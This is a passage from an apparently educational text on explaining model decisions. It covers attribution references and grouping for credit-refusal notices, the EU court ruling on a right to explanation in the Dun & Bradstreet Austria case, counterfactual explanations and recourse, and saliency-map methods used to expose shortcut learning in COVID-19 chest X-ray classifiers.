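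Nair and colleagues say that lenders commonly use a reference with very favourable values on every input. They consider something like the median more reasonable, and also discuss using the nearest point at which the model would have approved the applicant. Their illustration uses the 75th percentile of each input. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the passing score, because the notice should explain why the applicant failed to qualify rather than why they differ from an ideal customer. The first method suggested in the commentary supports this choice, but the second is a comparison with all applicants, so the regulation also permits other references.

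Requiring the reference to be close to the passing score still leaves many possible references. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, tested two ways of choosing among them on simulated credit files. They trained a boosted ensemble to predict default, refused the riskiest 20% of applicants, and explained 400 refusals in each of five repetitions. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the applicant. People counted as similar if they ended up in the same leaves as the applicant in many of the model's trees.

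In this simulation, changing the reference changed the leading reason for 32% of the refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula, which the researchers had written themselves, changed it for about 7%, so the choice of reference had a much larger effect than errors in the model.

One applicant had a single account at least 90 days overdue and was using 53% of a $30,809 limit on revolving credit (credit cards and similar accounts). The table shows how the gap, in log-odds of default, is split among the groups of inputs.

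| Group of inputs | Random references | Similar references |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late payments | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Age of credit file | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Recent credit seeking | −0.18 | +0.02 |
| Instalment loans | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Public record | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Total gap | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The random references also used 53% of their limits on average, so revolving credit accounted for none of the gap. Only 54% of them had a late payment, so late payments accounted for more than the whole gap. All the similar references had a late payment, but they used only 27% of their limits on average. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this applicant because the change in the explanation between the two sets of references was unusually large.

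The age of the credit file is the second reason in the random column, although the applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old. The researchers designed the formula so that a younger file lowers the risk of people with high card use, so the model counted this applicant's long history against them. A lender could lawfully write "length of credit history" on the notice without stating whether the history was too long or too short, and the applicant would almost certainly conclude that it was too short.

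The 32% figure comes from a simulation, and the true share for real lenders could be lower or higher. It counts only changes in the first reason, and a notice with four reasons would often contain both the old leading reason and the new one. A four-reason notice would not have helped this applicant, however, because with random references revolving credit counted slightly in their favour and so would not have been listed.

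Sudjianto and Burakov also measured how much each group of inputs reveals about default once a lender knows the rest of the file. If the other information implies a 10% risk and adding card use raises it to 20%, the odds rise by a factor of 2.25. By this measure, both late payments and revolving credit were bad signs for the applicant in the table. A credit analyst can use this measure to check whether a factor is informative, but not to select the reasons for a notice, because those must explain the score the lender actually used.

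### Grouping inputs

A credit model may contain dozens of inputs about late payments, while a notice needs one reason that covers them. Sudjianto and Burakov warn that running TreeSHAP on the individual inputs and adding up the values in each group generally gives a different answer from treating the group as one input from the start.

Suppose a model deducts 30 points only when a person has a high credit card balance, a low card limit and a short credit history. Splitting the deduction equally gives each input 10 points, so the two card inputs add up to 20. If the lender instead treats balance and limit as one input before splitting, the 30 points are shared between two inputs and the card input gets 15. Another reason worth 17 points would rank below the card reason with the first method and above it with the second.

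Replacing whole groups keeps the balance, limit and percentage in use consistent, because they always come from the same person. But the result doesn't show whether the balance was too high or the limit too low. The lender still has to work that out before writing the notice.

### Nine tools and 3,000 refused applicants

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), a study by Stanford researchers and the non-profit FinRegLab, is the most detailed public test of these methods on real credit data. The researchers trained several models on American credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017. The two complex models, an XGBoost model and a neural network, used hundreds of inputs, while simpler models, including a logistic regression, used 44. The complex models were more accurate, with AUCs of 0.871 and 0.860, compared with 0.820 for the logistic regression.

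The researchers then took 3,000 credit card applicants whose risk of default was above 10% according to the XGBoost model, and treated them as refused. Five companies used their commercial tools to name four reasons for each refusal. The researchers added four open-source versions of SHAP and LIME, for a total of nine tools.

Nobody knew the true reasons for the refusals, so the researchers used two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for another applicant who closely matched the refused person on the four named inputs. If the model accepted that applicant, something other than the four inputs must have mattered. In the second, they improved the four inputs and checked whether the model then accepted the refused person. These tests resemble sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but the matched applicants in the first test are real people, which avoids running the model on impossible records.

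| Reasons for refusals by the complex models | Lookalikes accepted (low is good) | Applicants accepted after improving the four inputs (high is good) | Reasons shared by two tools of this type, out of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP, largest positive values (4 tools) | 4% | 13% | 1.79 |
| LIME (3 tools) | 28% | 3% | 0.31 |
| Four inputs chosen at random | 33% | 2% | not reported |

LIME was barely better than chance. Two other tools used SHAP but ranked inputs by the size of their values, ignoring the sign, and they also did worse than the four in the first row. Ranking this way can undermine a sound method because the largest value may belong to an input that helped the applicant, such as a long record of paying on time.

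Results for the logistic regression were closer. SHAP with positive values still did better on lookalikes (9% accepted, against 18% for LIME), but LIME did better when the researchers improved the inputs (16%, against 9% for SHAP). Blattner and Spiess suggest that LIME may have done poorly on complex models because it relies on a straight-line approximation.

The last column of the table is more worrying for applicants, because it shows that any two of the four best tools shared fewer than half their reasons on average. All four had passed the lookalike test, with 3% to 6% accepted. Credit files contain many overlapping inputs, so different sets of four inputs can identify the same kind of person. For example, one tool might list payments 30 days late and another payments 60 days late.

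Sorting the inputs into 14 broader categories, such as loan balance or severe delinquency, raised the agreement from 1.79 to 2.25 out of 4. Blattner and Spiess find this encouraging because real notices use broad reasons. But having fewer categories produces more matches even by chance, and at 2.25 two good tools would still usually produce different notices.

The reasons given also depend on the choice of model. For the same applicants, the SHAP tools with positive values gave reasons for the XGBoost model and the neural network that overlapped by only 30%. Some of that difference is legitimate, since the two models may really have refused people on different grounds. This can happen when many models have nearly equal accuracy, as with the rule lists for rearrest.

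Three limitations affect what the study can show about notices. The credit bureau hid the names of some inputs, so nobody could test how inputs are turned into the phrases that applicants read. Many of the 3,000 people were also far from the 10% threshold, which partly explains why improving four inputs so rarely led to approval. The tests compare tools only with each other and with chance, so they can't establish that even the best tool found the principal reasons.

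### Choosing between conflicting explanations

In their work on the disagreement problem, Krishna and colleagues studied what practitioners do when explanations conflict. The data scientists they interviewed considered explanations to be in conflict when they had different top inputs, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. The researchers then compared six explanation methods on four datasets and confirmed that such conflicts are common. When shown conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose between them, many practitioners relied on ad hoc rules of thumb.

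A lender also has a motive to choose the explanation that causes the least trouble. Barocas and colleagues warn that partial disclosure gives companies a great deal of power over what applicants learn. An applicant who sees four reasons cannot tell that another tool or reference would have produced different ones.

Defenders of Shapley methods can reply that much of this conflict arises because the question is left vague. Once a lender has fixed the model, the reference and the grouping, Baseline Shapley gives one exact answer, which an auditor with access to the model can reproduce. The simulation partly supports this defence. With the references held fixed, boosted ensembles from other software packages gave the same leading reason as the original for 94% to 97% of applicants. But an exact answer does not justify the choice of reference, as Sudjianto and Burakov themselves stress. The defence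 works only if the lender makes that choice in advance, for stated reasons, and applies it to every applicant.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that someone who sees only the attributions may do no better than guessing at how a model responds to small changes near the applicant's values. This limit holds even when everyone agrees on a baseline. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP. These conditions are essentially efficiency and additivity under other names. The theorem also assumes that the model could be any member of a fairly rich class, such as neural networks.

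A case with one input shows why. Suppose two models both give a score of 700 to someone who uses 20% of their card limit and 640 to someone who uses 80%. In the first model, the score falls steadily as card use rises from 20% to 80%. In the second, it falls to 620 at 70% and then rises steadily to 640 at 80%. With the 20% user as the baseline, both models attribute the full 60-point drop to card use, because completeness requires the inputs' contributions to add up to the difference in scores, and card use is the only input. But if the 80% user reduces their card use to 75%, the first model raises their score to 645 and the second lowers it to 630.

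Shapley values can still be useful for notices despite the theorem, because a notice explains why an applicant scored lower than the people who passed, and the 60 points describe that difference correctly in both models. Reading them as advice would be a mistake. Lenders can rule out the second model by requiring that higher card use never improves a score, and Nair and colleagues used a neural network with restrictions of this kind. These restrictions reduce the problem but don't remove it, since a permitted model could still give the same score for any card use between 75% and 80%, and lowering card use within that range would then not raise the score.

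Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on the relevant inputs. In the example, a single run at 75% would answer the question. A lender can do this easily, but applicants can't run the model themselves.

Blattner and Spiess found the same gap between reasons and advice. They also asked the companies which changes would get each refused applicant approved within a year. For about a third of the applicants, the suggested changes involved none of the inputs in the four reasons the same company had given for the refusal.

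## A refused phone contract in Vienna: telling people what would have changed the decision

American credit notices name the factors that counted against an applicant, but they don't have to say what would have led to approval. A European court has suggested that companies could tell people this. The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment from Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

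### An explanation that did not fit the refusal

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Dun & Bradstreet challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her anything more. It lost in October 2019.

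The company had given CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), this information suggested that her credit standing was very good. But the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay even €10 a month. The explanation was easy to understand but apparently unfaithful, since it did not describe what had produced the refusal.

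Winning did not get CK a better explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although the company had supplied nothing new. CK then went to Vienna's Administrative Court, which asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert listed four things:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
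- the mathematical formula
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so she could check the explanation. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, whether the GDPR requires all this.

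### What the Court of Justice requires

The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. Scholars had disputed this for years, partly because the regulation mentions an explanation only in its preamble. The Court reasoned from the purpose of the law that people cannot properly use their right to contest automated decisions if they don't know the reasons for them.

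A company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The explanation must be concise and in plain language, even if the system is complex. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand either. Dun & Bradstreet must also explain why the result it gave CK differed from the one that led to the refusal.

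The Court added that it could be enough to tell a person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. It left the Vienna court to decide whether this would be enough for CK.

A company that considers some of the information a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), confirms that the GDPR rules out an Austrian law that generally denied access in such cases. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) calls the judgment a first step, because credit agencies have long refused to reveal how much weight they give to each piece of data. Consumers still can't demand the weights directly, but a judge who sees the formula and other people's scores can check whether an explanation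 is faithful, even if CK isn't allowed to see them.

### Two more rights, and when they apply

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. A credit agency could therefore argue that it only supplies a number and that the lender makes the decision. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) describes how the Court of Justice had already rejected this argument in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

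Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive has a lower threshold, since it applies whenever a credit check involves automated processing of personal data. Consumers can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give their own view, and have a person review both the assessment and the decision. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), these rules apply from 20 November 2026, so lenders have had little time to show how they will comply. The directive covers credit, so it probably would not have helped CK with a phone contract.

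Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers the high-risk systems listed in an annex to the act, including those used in recruitment and life insurance. People can ask whoever uses such a system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The annex also lists credit scoring, but Górski argues that Article 86 does not apply there, because it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. *The Right to Explanation* (2025) describes the article as innovative but weak on enforcement and accountability.

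It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that amendments adopted that summer did not change it. The amendments did postpone the obligations for systems in the annex to 2 December 2027, a delay that Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says applies to sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so the general date seems to apply. However, the postponed sections include the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, so a company could argue that no system has that status until December 2027.

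### Searching for the nearest case that passes

The Court's suggestion resembles a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). An ideal counterfactual describes the smallest change to the person's data that would have changed the decision. A company can give one without revealing its formula, which makes the method attractive when the formula is a trade secret.

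A program finds the counterfactual by searching for altered data x′ that make this sum as small as possible:

λ · ( f(x′) − y′ )² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual data, f is the model's score, y′ is the score the person needs, and d is the distance between the actual and the altered data. The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises large changes. λ sets the balance between them, and the program raises it until the score for the altered data is close enough to the target.

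Suppose a lender uses this formula and approves anyone with at least 50 points:

score = 2 × income in thousands − 5 × missed payments

An applicant with an income of 24,000 and one missed payment scores 48 − 5 = 43. An income of 27,500 would be enough, since 55 − 5 = 50. An income of 25,000 with no missed payment would also be enough, since it scores 50. Removing the missed payment alone would give only 48.

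To decide which of the two passing cases is nearer, the program has to compare thousands of euros with missed payments. A common solution is to divide each change by the input's median absolute deviation (MAD). This is the median distance between people's values and the middle value, so a change counts as large if few people differ that much:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Suppose the MAD is 10,000 for income and 1 for missed payments. Raising income to 27,500 has a distance of 3,500/10,000 = 0.35. The other option has a distance of 1,000/10,000 + 1/1 = 1.1, so the program would recommend the higher income. If the lender's customers all earned similar amounts, the MAD for income would be smaller and the result could be different.

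| Way of measuring distance | Income 27,500, one missed payment | Income 25,000, no missed payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAD of income is 10,000 | **0.35** | 1.1 |
| MAD of income is 2,000 | 1.75 | **1.5** |
| Number of inputs changed | **1** | 2 |

In the first row, setting λ to 0.01 makes the penalty for missing the target too weak, so the best answer is an income of 26,250, which scores only 47.5. With λ = 1, the best answer is about 27,490, which scores 49.98.

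The program also needs limits on the values it may try. Without them, it would recommend −0.4 missed payments under the second distance measure, because that is the smallest change that gains seven points. In real credit data, more than half of all customers may never have missed a payment. The MAD of that input is then zero, and the program cannot divide by it. Someone at the lender has to choose a different scale, and that choice affects what applicants are told.

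### Choosing between answers

An applicant who expects a pay rise would benefit from knowing that an income of 27,500 is enough, while one who thinks the missed payment was recorded by mistake would learn more from the counterfactual about that payment. Wachter and colleagues recognised that several different counterfactuals are often more informative than the nearest one alone, and that the right distance measure depends on the case. But the company still decides which ones to show. Barocas and colleagues warn that partial disclosure gives companies power, and that applies here too. A company that wants to avoid questions about its payment records could mention only income.

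Many programs therefore search only for changes that people can make, an approach researchers call algorithmic recourse. Górski gives the example of a bank telling a 55-year-old that it would have approved someone aged 50 or younger. The applicant can't become younger, but might be able to cancel some credit cards. A recourse program would hold age fixed and search the other inputs.

Reporting only changes that people can make gives applicants more useful advice, but it can also hide grounds for a complaint. Applicants can't act on the statement about age, but it shows that the model counts age against older people, which they could use in a discrimination claim. It seems better to report both the changes people can make and those they can't, and to label them clearly.

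### From a changed input to a changed life

The score formula treats a missed payment as a number that can go from one to zero, but an applicant cannot undo a payment they missed. They can only wait until it no longer counts, or have it corrected if the record is wrong. Income is easier to change, but other circumstances may change with it. If the lender also deducted five points from anyone who had recently changed jobs, an applicant who reached 27,500 by moving to a new employer would score 45 and fail again. Wachter and colleagues suggested calculating the effect of a higher income together with the career change that produces it, so that the counterfactual describes a realistic situation. This requires knowledge of how people's circumstances are linked, which a credit model does not supply.

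A counterfactual describes how the model responds, which may differ from how the world works. An applicant could meet a minimum account balance by borrowing from a relative for a week, which would change the decision without making them more likely to repay. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, describe successful recourse as a change that leads the lender to approve the loan and the borrower to repay it.

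People may also draw conclusions that the advice doesn't support. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a bank that tells a refused applicant to raise their account balance to $14,000. If the bank's model is complex, the applicant might still be refused with $15,000, and small changes elsewhere in their file might affect the decision, but they will naturally assume otherwise.

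The lender may also have retrained its model by the time the applicant has followed the advice. If the new version deducts six points for a missed payment instead of five, the applicant who now earns 27,500 scores 49 and is refused again, while someone with 25,000 and no missed payment still passes. If the lender instead keeps the formula but raises the pass mark to 51, both fail. Counterfactuals are vulnerable to such changes because they give the smallest sufficient change, which leaves the applicant with no margin. An income of 28,000 would pass in either case, but it is more than the current model requires. Researchers have studied how to make recourse robust to model changes. A lender could also promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, which would move the risk from the applicant to the company that controls the model.

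### Showing that a decision was wrong

Recourse helps people who accept a decision and want a different one next time. CK wanted to contest hers, and the Court of Justice based the right to an explanation on people's need to contest decisions. Wachter and colleagues expected counterfactuals to help with this, and *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) examines how much they do.

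Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the help is limited. They call a decision incorrect if it differs from the one the lender's own threshold would give if applied to the applicant's true probability of repaying, given the inputs. In the example, an applicant who earns 27,400 and has one missed payment scores 49.8 and is refused. The counterfactual is an income of 27,500. The applicant might object that the lender should treat them the same as an otherwise identical person who earns 27,500. If that is right, at least one of the two decisions is incorrect, but it could be the other person's approval.

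Other methods have the same weakness. LIME's local surrogate, for example, might show that asking for a larger loan raises the chance of approval. This looks like an error, and if the surrogate fits well enough, some of the model's estimates nearby must be wrong. But correcting them might not change anyone's decision. Freiesleben and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Anchors, a method that looks for conditions under which the model almost always gives the same decision.

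These proofs assume that the applicant's intuition is correct, but it often is not. A lender can have good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, and a very high income may come from unstable self-employment.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision. The first is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the lender could have trained 100 equally trustworthy models, of which 70 refuse the applicant and 30 approve. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this person. The 24-year-old whom one rule list rated low-risk and another high-risk could have made this argument. The argument fails if the lender has good grounds for preferring its own model.

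The second kind is an error in the data. Freiesleben and colleagues want applicants to see the data held about them and to run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs. Suppose the applicant who scored 43 really earns 25,000, and the missed payment belongs to someone with the same name. Running the model on the correct data gives 50, so the refusal depended on the errors.

The third is relevant information that the model did not use. A student flagged for cheating by software could produce earlier drafts of the essay, and a loan applicant could show a signed contract for a better-paid job. The lender has to judge how much weight to give the contract, because the model has no input for it.

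Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already give people rights to all three. They acknowledge that lenders would face extra work and might have to expose business secrets. Running a model on corrected data is itself a counterfactual test, so their result is less damaging to counterfactuals than it first appears. In this test the applicant chooses what to change, using knowledge the lender doesn't have, whereas a program looking for the nearest passing case would find the true data only by luck. The Court's suggestion could therefore help people contest decisions if they can name the variation they want tested, and the GDPR separately entitles them to see their data.

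### Justifying a decision

Górski thinks companies should not give consumers technical explanations. Presenting weights and attributions that applicants cannot use creates what he calls a "regulatory fiction", in which companies comply with the law on paper but leave people no better informed. Studies he cites found that even lawyers were unsure what to make of the output of LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM. Some courts also required little explanation before the 2025 judgment. For example, an Amsterdam appeal court required only the general weights of the factors, not the reasons for the individual result.

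SmarterArticles reports a similar complaint in a 2026 systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber, who found that most research meant to connect law with explainable AI fails to do so.

Górski would replace technical explanations with justifications, which set out the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument that leads from them to the decision. He points out that we expect a judge to give reasons that others can examine, not to describe the neurons that fired during the trial.

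A judge's written reasons can differ from the real ones, and a bank could likewise write a sound justification that has nothing to do with why its model refused someone. Jacovi and Goldberg warned about such plausible but unfaithful explanations. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolarova and Schmude, 2025) avoids part of the problem by defining justifications as the norms and values behind a system's use, not as generated rationalisations of single decisions. It argues that people should receive this information as well as an account of how the model works. This fits the Court's judgment better than Górski's proposal does, because a company must still describe the procedure it actually applied.

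### Fewer appeals

In an experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin, people who received an explanation were less willing to appeal, which suggests that explanations may not mainly help people challenge decisions. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, describes how 859 British adults imagined losing a court case in which the court had used AI. One group was told how the AI worked in general, another was told how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation.

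| Average rating, on a seven-point scale | No explanation | How the AI works | How it reached this recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 | 4.33 |

Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. The researchers attribute most of the gain in trust to a feeling that the court had treated people with respect.

The general description, which contained nothing about the person's own case, reduced the wish to appeal almost as much as the specific one. This suggests that people responded largely to getting any explanation at all. If so, an inaccurate explanation might have a similar effect, and a company that wants fewer complaints would have little reason to make its explanations faithful.

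Fewer appeals would be good if the people who gave up had weak cases. To find out, researchers would need to give participants both correct and incorrect decisions and check whether explanations make people more likely to challenge the incorrect ones.

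## Chest X-rays: heat maps and what they show of the model

Explanations can also help researchers discover that an accurate model relies on the wrong evidence. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that detected the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way and found that they relied largely on signs of where an image came from. Researchers call such a sign a shortcut because it predicts the right answer in the training data without being evidence of disease.

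### Recognising the source instead of the disease

The earlier groups had taken their COVID-19 images from one source and their other images from another. DeGrave and colleagues copied this design with 112,120 X-rays from an American hospital, none showing COVID-19, and 408 images from journal articles and websites, most showing it. Almost any difference between the sources, such as the style of lettering on the films, therefore predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues also built a second dataset, which they expected to be fairer, with both kinds of image from the Valencia region of Spain.

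DeGrave and colleagues tested each network on new images from its own dataset and on images from the other one:

| Training images | AUC on the same dataset | AUC on the other dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American hospital, journals and websites | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The first network lost about half its advantage over guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.5, and the second lost more. Simpler models had the same problem. Differences in the labels did not explain the drop either. Someone can have a positive laboratory test and clear lungs, so the researchers relabelled the Valencia images by whether a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. The AUC on the other dataset was still only 0.74.

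The drop in AUC showed that something was wrong, but not what the networks were using. To find out, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps, or heat maps, with the Expected Gradients method. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, the corners of the image, and the diaphragm, which radiologists do not routinely use to look for COVID-19.

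The researchers also trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), a system that learns to produce realistic images, to make X-rays without COVID-19 resemble those with it, and the reverse. The GAN made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but it often changed the side markers and the image borders too. These altered images are a kind of counterfactual explanation, and the classifiers reliably assigned them to the opposite class.

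Finally, the researchers edited X-rays by hand to test what the maps had suggested. They swapped the side markers between two images, and in a third they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images.

| Edit | Predicted chance of COVID-19 before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COVID-19 image receives the other image's marker | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Image without COVID-19 receives the COVID-19 image's marker | 0.0001% | 50% |
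| Image without COVID-19 has its shoulders moved up | 0.001% | 0.8% |

For comparison, they made 1,000 similar edits with random patches of the same size. At most four of these had a larger effect than the real edit. The table covers only three images, and none of the edits clearly reversed a diagnosis, but a marker that raises the predicted risk from one in a million to one in two plainly matters to the network's predictions.

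Tests at another hospital don't catch every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks can recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam passed from front to back or back to front, even on images from new hospitals. If either correlates with COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network can use it and still pass the external test. The researchers conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease.

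The problem predates COVID-19. In 2018, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* reported an AUC of 0.931 for a network trained and tested on images from two American hospital systems, but 0.815 on images from a third. Ranking patients from the first two systems without their images, only by how common pneumonia was in their system, gave an AUC of 0.861.

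Doctors probably did not rely much on the COVID-19 networks, since they usually diagnosed the disease with a laboratory test. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the researchers worked, notes that several hospitals had installed one such model, COVID-Net, but that it was unclear whether they used it in patient care or only for research.

### Plain gradients

The simplest saliency map shows the gradient of the network's score with respect to each pixel, which measures how quickly the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. A program calculates the gradients for all pixels in one backward pass through the network, then colours the pixels with the largest gradients.

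A slope describes only very small changes, and this can make it misleading. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a tiny network with one input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

If a model's output rises from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1, the slope at x = 2 is 0. The gradient therefore gives x no importance, even though reducing x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. The same can happen when an X-ray contains far more evidence of disease than the network needs for a high score. Making one cloudy patch slightly clearer doesn't change the score, so the heat map may not highlight that patch.

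### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues solve this problem by adding up the slopes along a path. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline image x′, often a completely black one, and gradually turns it into the actual image x. The attribution of pixel i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

Here α is the share of the path completed, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual image. The integral is the pixel's average slope along the path, and the first bracket is the total change in the pixel's brightness. Programs approximate the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

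In the example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the change of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the full difference between f(2) and f(0). This property is called completeness, and it holds for any number of pixels:

Σ IGᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

Shapley values add up to the same total as Integrated Gradients but can divide it differently. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is 0 for both, and the actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives the first input all the credit because it is the smaller one along the whole path from the baseline. The Shapley value gives each input half because raising either one alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

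The choice of baseline also affects heat maps of X-rays. With a black baseline, any pixel that is black in the X-ray gets an attribution of exactly zero, because it doesn't differ from the baseline. Air looks dark on an X-ray, so a network could rely on the darkness of healthy lungs without the map showing it. Expected Gradients reduces this problem by averaging over many baselines. DeGrave and colleagues used X-rays of patients without COVID-19 as baselines, so their maps explain why an image's score differed from the scores of those patients.

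### Grad-CAM

Most image networks of the 2010s were convolutional, meaning that they slide small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly one pattern appears at each position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, which still record positions but respond to larger structures than single pixels do. The procedure has four steps:

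1. Run the network on the image and choose a class, such as pneumonia, with score y.
2. For each feature map Aᵏ, calculate the slope of y with respect to every cell and take the average. This gives the map's weight, αₖ.
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add up the results, and replace negative values with zero: max(0, Σ αₖAᵏ).
4. Enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the image and lay it over the picture.

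If two feature maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.3, a cell where their values are 4 and 0 gets 0.5 × 4 = 2 and shows up in the heat map. A cell where their values are 2 and 4 gets 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, which becomes zero. The heat map therefore shows only evidence for the chosen class. Like plain gradients, Grad-CAM uses slopes at the actual image, so it can have the same flattening problem.

Grad-CAM maps are coarse. In the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid had 14 by 14 cells. On an X-ray 40 centimetres wide, each cell would be about 3 centimetres wide, larger than many tumours and most side markers.

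*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* applied Grad-CAM and a gradient method to one network's correct detections. Both methods highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart, but the finer gradient maps also highlighted heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and written annotations. An auditor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps could easily have missed these possible shortcuts.

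### Randomising the network

A heat map cannot explain what a network has learned if replacing the network's weights with random numbers leaves the map unchanged. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In the first, they randomised the weights layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared each new map with the original. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

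Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the weights were randomized. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. People may find such a map convincing because the edges outline the object they expected to see.

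Randomising the top layers destroyed Integrated Gradients' pattern of positive and negative attributions almost immediately, but the outline of the object, a bird in one example, remained visible. The method multiplies slopes by pixel values, so features of the original picture appear in the map even when the slopes are meaningless. Someone who views only the size of the attributions, not their signs, could mistake a random network's map for a real explanation.

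*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the images and the task. If each picture contains a single object, a good map and an edge detector will both highlight it. The study therefore used pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation now passed, as did plain gradients, because its maps highlighted whichever object determined the label. This weakens the case against Guided Backpropagation, but a viewer still could not have used the maps from the original experiment to tell a trained network from a random one.

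Passing the tests is weak evidence that a map shows what the model uses. A program that coloured pixels at random, with the network's weights as the random seed, would pass because it would produce a completely different map whenever the weights changed. Adebayo and colleagues present their checks as a way to rule methods out, but later papers sometimes claim more. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that the maps of its new network changed greatly after randomisation, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses.

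### Removing pixels and retraining

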